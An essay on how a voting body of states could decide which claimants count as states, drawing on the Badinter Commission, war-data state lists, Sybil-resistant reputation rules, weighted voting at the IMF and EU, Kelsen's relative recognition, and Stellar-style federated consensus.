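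The Community's foreign ministers, not the judges, set the criteria for recognition. On 16 December 1991 they published a list of conditions for new states in eastern Europe and the Soviet Union. Besides having a people, a territory and a government, these states had to respect democracy, minority rights and existing borders, and accept commitments on disarmament. The ministers also reserved the right to consider "the political realities in each case". The Yugoslav republics had one week to apply. Four did, and the Commission gave its opinions on their applications on 11 January 1992.

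| Republic | The Commission's opinion | What the Community's governments did |
|---|---|---|
| Slovenia | met the conditions | recognised it on 15 January |
| Macedonia | met the conditions | withheld recognition until after it joined the UN in April 1993 |
| Croatia | fell short on the status of minorities | recognised it on 15 January |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | had not shown its people's will, because it had held no referendum | recognised it in April, after a referendum |

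Macedonia is the clearest case of governments ignoring the advice. Greece, a member of the Community, objected to the republic's name, which it saw as a claim to the Greek region of Macedonia. The ministers had added a condition about names that might imply such claims. Macedonia amended its constitution to disclaim any foreign territory, and the judges found that the name implied no claim, but the Community still refused to recognize the republic.

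Craven counts Croatia as a second departure from the Commission's advice. Rich disagrees because he thinks Croatia's president filled the gap by writing to Badinter to accept the missing provisions in principle. The letter makes the decision look better, but the judges had asked Croatia to complete the law on minorities, and a promise in principle falls short of that. Germany hadn't waited for the advice. It recognised Croatia and Slovenia on 19 December, three days after the ministers had agreed on the procedure.

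Even a fair commission can produce an odd list of states if someone else sets the criteria. In Bosnia, the governments did what the Commission had suggested. The Serb minority, nearly a third of the population, boycotted the referendum, and more than 99% of those who took part voted for independence. Within weeks of recognition, Yugoslav soldiers had kidnapped the republic's president at Sarajevo airport. Rich points out that Bosnia could hardly be described as independent when it joined the UN, while Macedonia met all the traditional criteria for statehood and went unrecognised.

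The Commission also had to decide whether Yugoslavia was losing some of its republics or falling apart. A Yugoslavia that had only lost some republics would keep its treaties and its UN seat, but if it was falling apart, no single republic could claim to be the old state. In their first opinion, late in 1991, the judges said that Yugoslavia was "in the process of dissolution". Craven thinks this was premature, because only Slovenia and Croatia had declared independence and the federal bodies were still working in a reduced form. In July 1992 the judges found that the process was complete. The UN followed the same reasoning that September when it refused to let Serbia and Montenegro continue the old membership.

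Russia had taken over the Soviet Union's seat only months earlier. Russia had 76% of the Soviet Union's land and 51% of its people, while Serbia and Montenegro had 40% of Yugoslavia's land and 45% of its people. Craven doesn't think these figures alone can decide the matter. The other former Soviet republics' agreement counted heavily in Russia's favour, but Serbia and Montenegro had no such agreement from their neighbours.

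### Who appoints the judge?

The Commission was supposed to have three members from the European Community and two from Yugoslavia. But Yugoslavia's federal presidency couldn't agree on its two, so under the rules the other three chose them. All five members were constitutional court presidents from Community countries: France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Belgium. Serbia and Montenegro challenged the Commission's authority and later complained that governments were treating its advice as judgments. They may well have lost before any panel, but it didn't help that the governments deciding on recognition had appointed the first three members of this one.

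The Community changed how the panel was chosen in January 1993. Its ministers still appointed three of the five members, but the president of the International Court of Justice chose the fourth and the president of the European Court of Human Rights the fifth. In a formal dispute, each side could add a member of its own, though nobody ever used this provision. It is useful for contested states because it would let a claimant help choose the panel without giving the claimant a vote among states.

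Letting courts appoint the judges moves the choice further from the governments involved, but states still have a role. The General Assembly and the Security Council elect the judges of the International Court, so the Court's authority over a list of states would depend on the UN's list. Somebody also decides who can bring a case. The Community invited only Yugoslavia's six republics to apply for recognition. Kosovo was a province of Serbia, so its leaders couldn't use that procedure to put their claim to the judges.

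A judge therefore needs authority from a founding list, or something like it. The advantage of a panel is that states could appoint it years before they knew which claims it would hear, and it would have to publish its reasons. The Macedonian case suggests that the panel's findings should also change the list automatically. If governments can treat the findings as advice, a single determined member may be able to hold up a claimant that has passed every test.

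### Britain and France as gatekeepers

Researchers who study war also need a list of states, if only to count how often states fight each other. The most widely used one comes from the Correlates of War project, which J. David Singer founded at the University of Michigan in 1963. For 1816 to 1919, the list includes a territory as a state if it had more than 500,000 people and diplomatic missions from both Britain and France, each headed by someone ranked chargé d'affaires (one step below a minister or ambassador) or higher. From 1920, it includes a territory if it belonged to the League of Nations or the UN, or if it had more than 500,000 people and missions from any two major powers.

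Singer and his colleagues chose Britain and France because other governments tended to follow their lead. The rule takes the statehood of these two for granted, so they are in effect its founding list. It avoids having to count dozens of recognitions, some of them doubtful, but it also produces a mostly European list. Of the 23 states on the project's list for 1816, only the United States and the Ottoman Empire weren't European powers.

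Gleditsch and Ward (1999) proposed a different rule in *A Revised List of Independent States since the Congress of Vienna*. They count a territory if it has more than 250,000 people, runs its own affairs with relative autonomy, and is a distinct entity in the eyes of local actors or of the state it depends on. They don't ask whether Britain or France had sent anyone. This brings several countries onto the list decades earlier:

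| Country | First year on the Correlates of War list | First year on the Gleditsch–Ward list |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1860 | 1816 |
| Japan | 1860 | 1816 |
| Siam (now Thailand) | 1887 | 1816 |
| Haiti | 1859 | 1816 |
| Ethiopia | 1898 | 1855 |
| Liberia | 1920 | 1847 |

Both lists begin in 1816, so a start date of 1816 means only that the country already qualified then. China was a state long before 1860, but the Correlates of War project counts it only from that year, when Britain and France had just fought a war to make its government accept their diplomats in Beijing. Britain, one of the two gatekeepers, had also attacked China in the First Opium War of 1839 to 1842, but the project doesn't count this as a war between states because China didn't yet meet its definition of a state.

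Gleditsch and Ward's rule doesn't always give the longer list. Nauru has been on the main Correlates of War list since it joined the UN in 1999, but Gleditsch and Ward put it on a separate list of microstates because it is far too small for their main one. Their rule also leaves more to judgment, because deciding how much autonomy is enough is harder than checking for an embassy. But the Correlates of War project still lists Taiwan, which lost its UN seat in 1971 and its last embassy from a major power in 1979, so its compilers evidently don't apply their written rule mechanically.

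The choice of gatekeepers affects some of historians' statistics, but for a quorum it would decide who votes. If Britain and France were the gatekeepers today, Palestine and Kosovo would both be on the list, since both governments recognise them. If the gatekeepers were the United States and China, neither would be, because the United States doesn't recognise Palestine and China doesn't recognise Kosovo. If recognition by either the United States or China were enough, Palestine and Kosovo would both be on the list, but either power could also add client states without the other's agreement.

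### What a trusted starting point can do

A result in computer science gives a reason to treat some participants differently from the start. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) studies rules that turn a network of trust into a reputation score for each participant. A rule is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of who trusts whom, not on who the participants are. The paper proves that no symmetric rule can resist Sybil attacks, except trivial rules that give everyone the same score.

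Their proof also applies to states. Suppose that state V scores higher than state W. W's government sets up a puppet copy of every state in the world and has the puppets accept one another in the same pattern as the real states. A symmetric rule depends only on the pattern of acceptances, so it gives V's puppet double the same score as V. W's government now controls an identity that scores as high as V, although no real state has changed which states it accepts.

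In practice nobody could create a second set of 193 states, and much smaller groups could exploit a plain count of acceptances anyway. But the theorem shows why no more sophisticated formula for counting acceptances would be safe if it treated every claimant alike and anyone could create states at will.

Some rules with a trusted starting point resist the attack. Roughly, one of them traces chains of acceptances outwards from a trusted state. For example, the trusted state accepts B, B accepts C, and C accepts the claimant. The claimant's score is the largest number of chains that can reach it with no two sharing an acceptance, which mathematicians call the maximum flow.

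Puppets can accept one another under this rule, but every chain that reaches them must enter through a real state's acceptance. If W scores five, none of its puppets can score more than five, however many it creates. A territory that only puppets accept scores zero if no chain leads in from outside.

But this protection is too weak for a voting system. Suppose that W has a score of five and creates five new states, and that all six accept one another. Each new state then also scores five, because one chain reaches it directly from W and four more reach it through the other new states. If the quorum is five, W's government has turned one vote into six. Under Cheng and Friedman's definition, this isn't a successful attack, because none of the new identities has a higher score than W had alone. That is reasonable for reputation, since people usually deal with one identity at a time, but an election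 counts every identity's vote.

Whether a system can prevent Sybil attacks depends partly on how the benefit of an attack is defined. Seuken and Parkes proved that reputation systems with three particular properties can't prevent the most profitable Sybil attacks. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) define the benefit more strictly, and under their definition the impossibility no longer holds. For a recognition quorum, the benefit to measure is the total number of votes one government controls.

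## Which voting rules remove the gain from creating states?

Suppose that 30 acceptances are enough to admit a newcomer to a body of 100 members, and that every other decision takes more than half the votes. Thirty allied governments lose any ordinary vote if the other 70 vote against them. But the 30 can admit 41 new states that they control, which gives them 71 votes out of 141, a majority. The other 70 can't stop them, because votes against a newcomer have no effect under a count threshold.

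Requiring a simple majority for admission gives only limited protection when important decisions take two-thirds of the votes. In a body of 100 states, a bloc of 51 is 16 votes short of the 67 it needs, but it can admit 47 new states that vote with it and then hold 98 of 147 votes, exactly two-thirds. The number of votes needed for admission rises as the body grows, but each new state also votes to admit the next one.

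In general, a bloc with b of n votes that needs a share t must add x states so that b + x ≥ t(n + x). The smallest such x is (tn − b)/(1 − t), which is 47 in the second example. A bloc that can admit members but lacks the share for some other decision can eventually reach that share by admitting more. Admission should therefore require at least as large a share as any decision the new members will vote on, so that any bloc big enough to admit its client states already has the votes it would have created them to provide.

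The required share should be of the whole membership, not of the votes cast. Otherwise, under a two-thirds rule, 40 members could admit their clients whenever only 60 vote. Even a strict rule lets a bloc protect a majority it already has by admitting clients. A bloc with 67 of 100 votes loses its two-thirds majority if one ally defects. If it admits 50 clients, it has 117 of 150 votes and keeps that majority even if 17 defect.

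A high threshold also lets a minority keep out a genuine state. If admission takes two-thirds of 100 members, 34 can block it. If the body takes its gravest decisions by 85% and admission has to meet the same threshold, 16 can block every newcomer. Machover (2007), in *Penrose’s Square-Root Rule and the EU Council of Ministers*, discusses a standard measure of how hard a threshold makes it to pass a proposal, which is the chance that the proposal would pass if every possible way of voting were equally likely. In a body of 100 equal members, that chance is 46% when 51 votes are enough and less than one in 2,000 when it takes 67. Governments don't vote at random, and most applicants to the UN have won easily, so a high threshold is much less of an obstacle for uncontroversial newcomers and mainly affects contested states.

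### Votes in proportion to population

Another approach is to let new states in but give their creator no extra votes. For this to work, the voting weights of a country's parts must always add up to the weight of the original country. Mathematicians call such a weight additive.

If weight depends only on population, additivity requires it to be proportional to population. Let c be the weight of a state with one inhabitant. A state of two could split into two states of one, so its weight must be 2c. A state of three could split into a state of two and a state of one, so its weight must be 3c, and so on up to cn for a state of n people. The same argument works for anything a country divides among its parts when it splits, such as land or gold reserves.

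One vote per state is far from additive, since a country that splits into four gets four votes instead of one. In 1946 Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, proposed an intermediate rule for the UN General Assembly, in which each country's weight would be proportional to the square root of its population. A country of 100 million people would have a weight of 10,000. If it split into four countries of 25 million, each would have 5,000, for a total of 20,000. Splitting into k equal parts multiplies the total weight by √k, so Penrose's rule reduces the gain but doesn't remove it.

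Penrose wanted to give every citizen the same influence. He measured voting power by the chance that one vote changes the outcome when everybody else votes at random, as *Square root voting in the Council of the European Union* (2007) explains. In a country of N voters, one citizen's chance of deciding a national vote is roughly proportional to 1/√N. A voter in a country with 100 million voters therefore has half the chance of a voter in a country with 25 million, so the larger country needs twice the power in the Assembly to make up for it.

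By this reasoning, the four parts deserve their 20,000 if they are separate countries that make up their own minds. If one government decides how all four vote, they are still one country of 100 million for the purpose of voting, and the rule would give that country 10,000. So the rule is fair only if the parts are actually independent, and an attacker creates parts that only appear to be.

Votes within a single country may also not be independent. Kirsch (2006) studies which weights are fair in that case. If most people in each country tend to lean the same way, the typical margin of a national vote grows in proportion to population, which favours weights proportional to population over weights proportional to its square root. Governments have shown little interest in the square-root rule. Poland argued hard for a version of it in the European Union in 2007 and, according to Machover, who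 supports the rule, was almost isolated.

### When power changes but weight doesn't

Even under additive weights, a split can change a country's power if power means the chance of casting the deciding vote. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) calculates the effect with two standard measures. In one of them, the Shapley–Shubik index, voters join a coalition one by one, and the voter whose arrival brings the coalition up to the threshold is pivotal. A voter's power is the fraction of all possible orders in which it is pivotal.

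In their simplest examples, three countries have two votes each, so each has a third of the power. One country then splits into two parts with one vote each. The result depends on the threshold:

| Votes needed, out of 6 | The country's power before the split | Its two parts' combined power after the split |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

When all six votes are needed, each of the four voters is indispensable, so they have equal power, and the two that are now parts of the same country together hold half of it. When five votes are needed, a part is pivotal only if it joins third, after both large countries and before the other part. That happens in 2 of the 24 possible orders for each part, so their combined power is 4/24, or one-sixth.

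Whether a rise in the power index from a third to a half matters depends on what members do with their power. A government that controls both parts could already block everything before the split, and it still can't pass anything alone. If weights are additive and that government casts all the votes of its parts, exactly the same proposals can pass as before. The index matters more when members divide money or offices according to their power, the situation Aziz and colleagues have in mind. If a fund needs every member's consent and pays each an equal share, the country that split collects two shares.

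A state that splits in two always gains less than a factor of two in power on either measure, and it can lose power by a much larger factor. Aziz and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a profitable split exists is NP-hard. Rey and Rothe (2013) show in *False-Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games is Hard for Probabilistic Polynomial Time* that the problem is probably even harder for the Shapley–Shubik index. As with choosing which newcomers to add, this hardness gives little protection when a government has only a few plausible options.

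### What population weights would change

Weighting votes by population would end the equality of states. India and China have about 35% of the world's people, so they could block any decision that needed a two-thirds majority. The seven most populous countries have just over half, enough to win any simple majority vote. Nauru would have fewer than two votes in every million. Small states would lose most of their protection, and larger governments would no longer have their main reason to consult them.

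*Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, which criticises the theory behind Penrose's rule, notes a point in favour of weighting votes by population: equal votes already underrepresent people in large countries. But weighting would also change which claims succeed. Most UN members apparently recognise Kosovo, but the countries that don't, including India, China, Indonesia, Brazil and Russia, contain more than half of the world's people. Kosovo would therefore win a simple majority if each state had one vote, but not if votes were proportional to population.

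Contested states would matter less as voters if votes were weighted by population. Palestine, Taiwan, Kosovo, Somaliland, Abkhazia and South Ossetia would be about 3% of the electorate under equal votes, but together they have less than 0.5% of the world's population, so including or excluding them under weighted votes would change very few results.

The parties would argue instead about whose people are whose. Taiwan has about 23 million inhabitants. If a quorum left Taiwan off the list, China would presumably claim their votes, although the government in Beijing has never ruled them. Ukraine and Russia would both claim the inhabitants of Donetsk. Governments also count their own people, and they would have a new reason to count generously. (Lebanon's last official census was in 1932.)

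Additive weights also reward conquest. A country that annexes its neighbour gains no votes when each state has one, but it gains all the neighbour's votes when votes are proportional to population. Aziz and colleagues find that taking over another voter always increases a voter's power as measured by the Shapley–Shubik index. A weighted voting rule would therefore have to stop states from gaining votes for the people in territory they have seized, and somebody would have to decide which territory counts as seized.

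The EU's Council, where national ministers vote, counts both states and people. Most of its decisions need the support of 55% of the member states, containing 65% of the EU's population. Under such a rule, a group with too few people can't pass anything, however many states it creates. But a populous group that is short of states could still gain by splitting, and opponents could split to bring the proportion of states in favour below 55%. Compared with Penrose's rule, the Council's system also favours the largest and smallest countries over the middle-sized ones, from Spain down to Ireland, according to *Penrose voting system and optimal quota*.

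### How the IMF weights its votes

The IMF, which listed 191 members in late 2026, has always weighted its members' votes. Each member gets the same number of "basic votes", plus votes in proportion to its quota, which sets how much money it must contribute. The United States has about 16.5% of the total, and Japan and China have just over 6% each. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund*, the most important decisions need 70% or 85% of the vote, so the United States can veto any that need 85%.

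When a country breaks up, its successors' IMF quotas add up to the original quota. After Czechoslovakia split in 1993, for example, the IMF divided its quota between the Czech Republic and Slovakia. But the successors together get more basic votes than the original country had, because each new member gets a full set. Originally every member had 250, so the total grew with the membership. Under a reform the IMF proposed in 2008, basic votes make up a constant share of all votes, about 5.5%, and new members share that pool with everyone else.

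The IMF limits the gain from splitting by fixing the share of votes that it divides equally among members. If one member became ten, the IMF would have 200 members, and the ten would together hold a twentieth of this pool. That is less than 0.3% of all votes, up from about 0.03% for the single member. In an organisation of the same size with one vote per member, the split would raise the country's share from about 0.5% to 5%.

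Splitting a country would bring a small further gain under the formula that guides quotas. The formula combines national income, openness to trade, the variability of trade and capital flows, and reserves, then raises the result to the power of 0.95, which slightly favours small economies. That power alone would make the calculated quotas of four equal parts add up to about 7% more than the original country's. Their measured openness would also rise, because trade between them would now cross a border.

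Since newcomers usually bring few votes, the IMF can admit them by a simple majority without much risk to older members. But weighting votes hasn't settled who belongs. Taiwan's economy is about the size of Poland's, yet Taiwan has been outside the IMF since 1980, when it accepted the People's Republic as China's representative (Congressional Research Service, *China’s Role in the International Financial Institutions*, 2026).

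The weights are also hard to keep up to date. China's share of world output rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, almost three times its present share of the votes. *Para FMI, Brasil e Índia não precisam de empréstimos* (2026) reports that in the latest review of quotas, the IMF's members agreed to increase every quota by 50%, without moving votes between countries. Even that has been slow, and in May 2026 the board gave members another six months to consent, until 15 November, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026).

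Nordquist and Christoph (2024), in *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, describe the next review, due in 2028, as the first chance since 2010 to change the shares significantly. One obstacle they name is American and Japanese reluctance to give China a much larger role. The IMF (2026) has adopted principles for that review that call for shares to better reflect the world economy but rule out "excessive change" for any member at one time. IMF members disagree about whether the 2008 formula still works.

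A change in quotas needs 85% of the votes, and members cast those votes with their existing weights. The members who gain most from the present weights therefore have the largest say in whether to change them. The same circularity arises when the voters on a list decide who belongs on it.

### The UN's debate about very small states

A simpler rule would keep equal votes but refuse them to states below a certain size. In the 1960s, as the last colonies became independent, UN Secretary-General U Thant warned that many of the next applicants would be tiny. One territory had fewer than 100 people. He wrote in 1967 that "the line has to be drawn somewhere" and suggested separating the right to independence from the right to full membership.

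In August 1969 the United States raised this issue in the Security Council. Its ambassador, Charles Yost, counted about 65 territories that might become independent, according to the UN Security Council's *Fifteen Hundred and Fifth Meeting* (1969). Together they had 4.5 million people, 0.2% of the population of the existing members, but they would cast a third of the votes in an Assembly of about 190. He also argued that UN membership would be a burden for them, because the smallest annual contribution was $57,295 and an office in New York with a delegation would cost well over $100,000 a year more.

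The UN Security Council set up a committee of experts, which considered two plans. Its *Interim Report to the Security Council of the Committee of Experts* (1970) gives both texts. Under the American plan, "associate members" could speak in the Assembly but would neither vote nor pay. Under the British plan, a very small state would join as a full member but declare that it did not wish to vote, and in return would pay only a nominal contribution.

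Neither plan would have stopped a government from creating states for their votes, because both were voluntary. An associate member could apply for full membership whenever it thought it was ready. A state created only to vote would not have signed the British declaration. According to the UN Security Council's record of a 1970 meeting, one delegate asked whether a state could sign the declaration and later reapply for full membership.

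Many members disliked even a voluntary second class of membership. Nepal's delegate called the sovereign equality of states the basis of the UN system and said small states should judge for themselves whether they could afford membership. The UN Security Council's *Fifteen Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1969) records that Senegal's delegate opposed any new criteria and that Hungary's said a new kind of membership would require revising the Charter. Gunter (1977) notes in *What Happened to the United Nations Ministate Problem* that Britain had a conflict of interest because it had committed itself to supporting its former colonies' applications. The committee stopped meeting in 1971 without settling anything.

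Yost was about right on the size of the Assembly, which now has 193 members, but too pessimistic about its composition. Several territories on such lists never became independent, and the break-up of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia added many larger states. States with fewer than a million people, Gunter's rough definition of a ministate, now cast about a fifth of the votes.

### Minimum sizes and waiting periods

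A minimum population does little to stop countries from splitting to gain votes. If every state needed a million people, more than thirty present UN members would lose their votes, but India could still divide itself into over 1,400 states. A minimum of ten million would exclude about half the UN's members, and India could still make more than 140 states. The rule would mainly affect small states that weren't created to gain votes, because the countries best able to create new states have large populations. Any particular minimum is also arbitrary, as France's delegate pointed out in the committee.

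A waiting period is more likely to work. The rule might admit new states at once but give them no vote for ten years. In the example of the thirty allies, the other 70 members could then use their majority to raise the admission threshold before the 41 newcomers could vote. In the example of the 51, the opponents are already a minority, so waiting helps them only if some of the bloc change sides or its clients start to vote independently.

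During the waiting period, the creator must keep each new state running without gaining a vote. This would discourage a government that wanted to win one particular vote, but not one that was patient or wanted the state for other reasons. Transkei lasted 18 years and Manchukuo 13. A twenty-year wait would have kept both from voting, but it would also have kept South Sudan, which separated from Sudan by agreement in 2011, from voting until 2031.

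The waiting period also needs a starting date. Somaliland has waited 35 years if the period starts with its declaration of independence in 1991, but only since December 2025 if it starts with its first recognition by a UN member. A government that took the declaratory view would choose the first date, and one that wanted to keep Somaliland from voting would choose the second.

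## Can each state keep its own list?

The proposals so far are all meant to give every state the same list of voters. The alternative is for each state to decide for itself which others are states, and count votes accordingly.

Hans Kelsen, an Austrian legal theorist, gave the best-known argument that statehood already works this way. In *Recognition in International Law* (1941), he complained that lawyers used the word "recognition" for two entirely different acts. Kunz describes both in *Critical Remarks on Lauterpacht's "Recognition in International Law"*. The political act expresses a government's willingness to have relations with the other side, and the government is free to withhold it. The legal act is a finding that an entity meets international law's conditions for statehood.

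Kelsen thought that law can't attach consequences to "naked facts" until a competent authority has established them by a proper procedure. A court, for example, has to find that a man killed somebody before a judge can imprison him for it. International law sets conditions for statehood but has no central authority to say who meets them, so each existing state has to make the finding for itself. One state's finding doesn't bind another, so the same entity can be a state in law for Kenya and not for Spain.

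Kelsen hadn't always believed this. In the 1920s he held the declaratory view, and Kunz, who counted himself among Kelsen's intellectual heirs, preferred that earlier version. Lauterpacht built on the later one, but added a duty to recognise any state that qualified. Briggs (1949) suggests in *Recognition of States: Some Reflections on Doctrine and Practice* that without this duty, a new state might be bound by international law towards some countries and not others. If every government followed the duty, their lists would tend to converge. Kelsen held that states were free to refuse recognition, so his theory gives no reason to expect the lists to converge.

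### What relative statehood settles

On Kelsen's theory, Israel and Somaliland can exchange ambassadors without asking anyone else whether Somaliland is a state. Only their own two findings matter.

Kunz called it absurd that, under this theory, the same entity both exists and doesn't exist. This is less of a problem if "state" describes a relation, as "creditor" does, since a man can be a creditor of one bank and not of another. The practical objections are harder to answer. Crawford (2019), in *Recognition of states and governments*, asks whether a government may treat an entity it doesn't recognise as a non-state, for example by annexing its territory. If statehood is wholly relative, it is hard to see what would forbid this.

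Governments don't behave as if each were free to keep its own list of states. Crawford points out that Arab states which refuse to recognise Israel have long accused it of breaking humanitarian law, an accusation that assumes the law binds Israel. Briggs gives an example from 1922, before the United States recognised Albania. Albanian officials were taking American passports from American citizens of Albanian origin, and Washington protested. It also concluded an agreement with Albania that June, a month before recognising it.

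Briggs finds a similar difficulty in the independence of the Philippines. The United States recognised the new republic in a treaty that both signed on 4 July 1946, but the treaty took effect only in October. He asks how the Philippines could already sign a treaty if American recognition made it a state, and what would then stop the United States from taking its statehood away.

The International Court had a chance to rule on the question when Bosnia accused Yugoslavia of genocide. Yugoslavia argued that Bosnia couldn't bring the claim because the two had not recognised each other at the time of the events. The Court rejected this argument because the two had since recognised each other in the Dayton peace agreement of 1995, so any defect was only procedural and Bosnia could cure it by filing again. The Court therefore didn't settle what either country would have owed the other without the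 Dayton agreement.

Relative statehood therefore works much better for embassies and trade deals, which governments are free to refuse anyway, than for protection from invasion. Kilibarda's exception for special rules of international law allows for such protection.

### Counting votes on separate lists

A recognition quorum could also use private lists. A claim would take effect for each state once enough entities on that state's own list had accepted it.

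In the example of the thirteen entities, the six states that support government G also reject the contested three, so they count votes among the other ten and G wins by 6 to 4. The other seven entities count all thirteen, so for them G loses by 6 to 7. The vote changes nobody's position, because G is the rightful government only for the six that already supported it.

Separate counts can also bind a state that voted against a proposal. If nine of the ten support G and the contested three oppose it, G wins by 9 to 1 on the shorter list and 9 to 4 on the longer one. The vote binds the lone opponent among the ten, whichever list that state uses. As the margin test showed, most results don't depend on the list, so governments counting separately would usually agree on the outcome.

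When states disagree about who counts, some decisions can still hold for one group and not the other. Six states could open embassies with G while seven dealt with its rival. But an assembly can't give the same seat to two delegations, and a court can't have jurisdiction over a crime for only some of its members. In such cases, someone has to decide whose count the institution will follow.

One response is to make recognition collective. Finck, in *The State Between Fact and Law*, holds that recognition constitutes a state as a subject of international law, and examines collective recognition. Crawford discusses the version in which UN membership, or at least a UN call for recognition, completes a state's creation. This version does not adequately explain a state's status before admission, a period that lasted some 43 years for the two Koreas. It also relies again on a common electorate,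 the UN members who vote on admission.

### Agreement without a membership list

Computer scientists have tried to get a single answer out of private lists. The problem arises in payment networks, where many computers keep copies of the same record. If half the computers record that Anna paid Ben and the other half record that she paid Carol with the same money, she has spent it twice. The computers must agree on one version even though some may break down or send false information. A method for reaching this agreement is called Byzantine agreement, after a puzzle about generals who must coordinate an attack when some of them are traitors.

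In the traditional version, everybody knows who the participants are. Mazières, Losa and Gafni (2019), in *Simplified SCP*, give the usual arithmetic. If there are 3f + 1 participants and at most f of them are faulty, a decision needs 2f + 1 votes. Any two groups of that size share at least

2(2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1

participants. At most f of these are faulty, so at least one is reliable, and a reliable participant won't confirm two contradictory decisions.

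The UN fits this formula exactly. It has 193 members, so f is 64 and a decision needs 129 votes, which is also a two-thirds majority of the membership. Any two groups of 129 share at least 65 members, so even if 64 governments secretly promised their votes to both sides, two opposite decisions could not both pass.

This protection depends on the total number of claimants. If there were 258 and two factions recognised different sets of them, two groups of 129 might have no member in common.

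On the internet there is often no agreed total of participants. Web browsers rely on firms called certificate authorities to vouch for the identity of websites. In a 2017 talk, *Internet-level consensus is practical*, the computer scientist David Mazières asked how to get all of them to agree, and who "all" would be. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, trusted more than 180 authorities with more than 65 owners. Different operating systems had different lists, and some organisations used authorities of their own that outsiders didn't trust.

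Two years earlier, Mazières, in *The Stellar Consensus Protocol* (2015), had proposed a solution called federated Byzantine agreement. Stellar, a network for sending payments, uses it. Each participant chooses whom to trust, and no central office approves the choices. The method rests on two definitions:

- A quorum slice is a set of participants whose agreement is enough to convince one particular participant. It includes that participant, who may have several slices and needs only one of them to agree.
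- A quorum is a non-empty set of participants that contains at least one slice for each of its members.

A quorum in this sense is a group that can reach a decision, not a number of acceptances. The whole network has no such fixed number, and everybody's slices together determine which groups can decide.

### Two blocs and two outsiders

Suppose six states have to decide whether a territory is a state. A, B and C form one bloc, and D, E and F form the other. Each state has a single slice, which is its own bloc.

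The set {A, B, C} contains a slice for each of its members, so it is a quorum. The same is true of {D, E, F}. The first bloc can therefore decide that the territory is a state while the second decides that it isn't, and each will treat its decision as final. This can happen without anyone lying or making a mistake, because the two quorums have no member in common.

This would be a disaster for a payment network, but it would not necessarily stop the network from running. Losa, Gafni and Mazières show that the Stellar network could contain separate clusters, each of which keeps working and agrees internally. This result would fit Kelsen's view, since the territory is a state only for A, B and C.

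Now suppose each of the six states adds two outside states, X and Y, to its slice, so A's slice becomes {A, B, C, X, Y}. X and Y trust only each other. Every quorum now contains X and Y, because every state's slice includes both. If X and Y never confirm two contradictory decisions, the blocs can't reach opposite results. A, B and C don't need to trust D, E and F for this, or even accept that they are states.

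If only X is dishonest, it can tell the first bloc yes and the second bloc no, but Y still prevents opposite decisions because it will confirm only one of the two answers. If both are dishonest, the blocs can again reach opposite decisions.

To find out how much dishonesty a network can withstand, we delete the faulty members from every slice and check whether every two remaining quorums still overlap. Deleting X leaves Y in every quorum, so they still overlap, but deleting both X and Y leaves {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}, which don't. Specialists call this overlap "quorum intersection despite ill-behaved nodes", where a node is a participating computer. No method can guarantee agreement without it, and Barry and others note in a draft specification that it is also sufficient for Stellar's method.

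If X or Y stops answering, no state has a complete slice and nobody can decide anything, so each of them has a veto. Together they can also decide without the other states, because {X, Y} is a quorum, and no other quorum can then decide the opposite. Having X and Y also require the agreement of at least one state from each bloc would limit this power, but the only quorum would then be all eight states, because each bloc member's slice includes the rest of its bloc.

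| Whom the states trust | Who would have to be dishonest to produce opposite decisions | Whose silence stops every decision |
|---|---|---|
| Each trusts only its own bloc | nobody | no single state's |
| The blocs also trust X and Y, who trust only each other | both X and Y | X's or Y's |
| The same, but X and Y also need a state from each bloc | both X and Y | anybody's |

Slices also give some protection against a government that creates states to gain votes. Suppose A sets up fifty puppet states. If they all trust one another, they form a quorum of fifty, but no other state has them in its slices, so their decision affects no one else. If A adds them to its own slice, its decisions will depend on them, and so will those of B and C, which have A in their slices. But A could already block B and C by staying silent, so the puppets give it no new power over either. Under a count threshold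 of 30, the fifty could recognise one another and bind every other state.

### Different lists in the same organisation

Governments that disagree about who is a state often belong to the same organisations. Five of the EU's 27 members don't recognise Kosovo. The day after Kosovo declared independence in 2008, the EU's foreign ministers agreed that each member would decide for itself how to deal with it.

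The EU has nevertheless worked extensively with Kosovo. It sent police, judges and prosecutors there, and in 2015 it signed an agreement on trade and cooperation with Kosovo's government. The EU signed as a single body, so Spain and the other four did not have to sign separately, and the agreement states that it does not constitute recognition by the EU or any of its members. For years the EU put an asterisk after Kosovo's name in its documents, with a footnote that left Kosovo's status open.

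Spain objected when the European Commission let Kosovo's telecoms regulator take part in the work of an EU body open to "third countries". In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the decision because the Commission had lacked the power to take it alone. But the judges accepted that Kosovo could be a third country under EU law even if some members did not regard it as a state. As at the IMF, it was easier to agree on "country" than on "state".

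The EU can't avoid the question this way when it decides on membership. Kosovo applied in December 2022. Under the EU's founding treaty, any "European State" that respects the EU's values may apply, but admission needs the consent of every member, so any of the five that don't recognize Kosovo can block its admission.

This supports private lists less than it seems to. The 27 governments disagree about Kosovo but agree on who the 27 are, so they can always tell whether a vote has passed. The UN works the same way. Crawford thinks that members which don't recognise each other must still respect each other's basic rights, although they needn't exchange ambassadors or make bilateral treaties. They can disagree about statehood in the General Assembly because the membership list determines whose votes count. Neither organisation has tried to manage without such a list.

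### Is the overlap a founding list under another name?

A critic could say that X and Y are just a founding list with two names. Every state has to include them if it wants its decisions to agree with everybody else's, which gives them the power that Britain and France have as trusted recognisers in the Correlates of War rule. But nobody appointed X and Y. They matter only because other states chose to trust them, and each state can change its slices without a vote.

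Stellar's history offers some evidence on both sides. Anyone can join the network, but in 2019 it depended on very few participants. *Is Stellar As Secure As You Think?* (2019) examined what would happen if particular computers failed. It found that losing just two, both run by the Stellar foundation, would have stopped all the others from reaching agreement.

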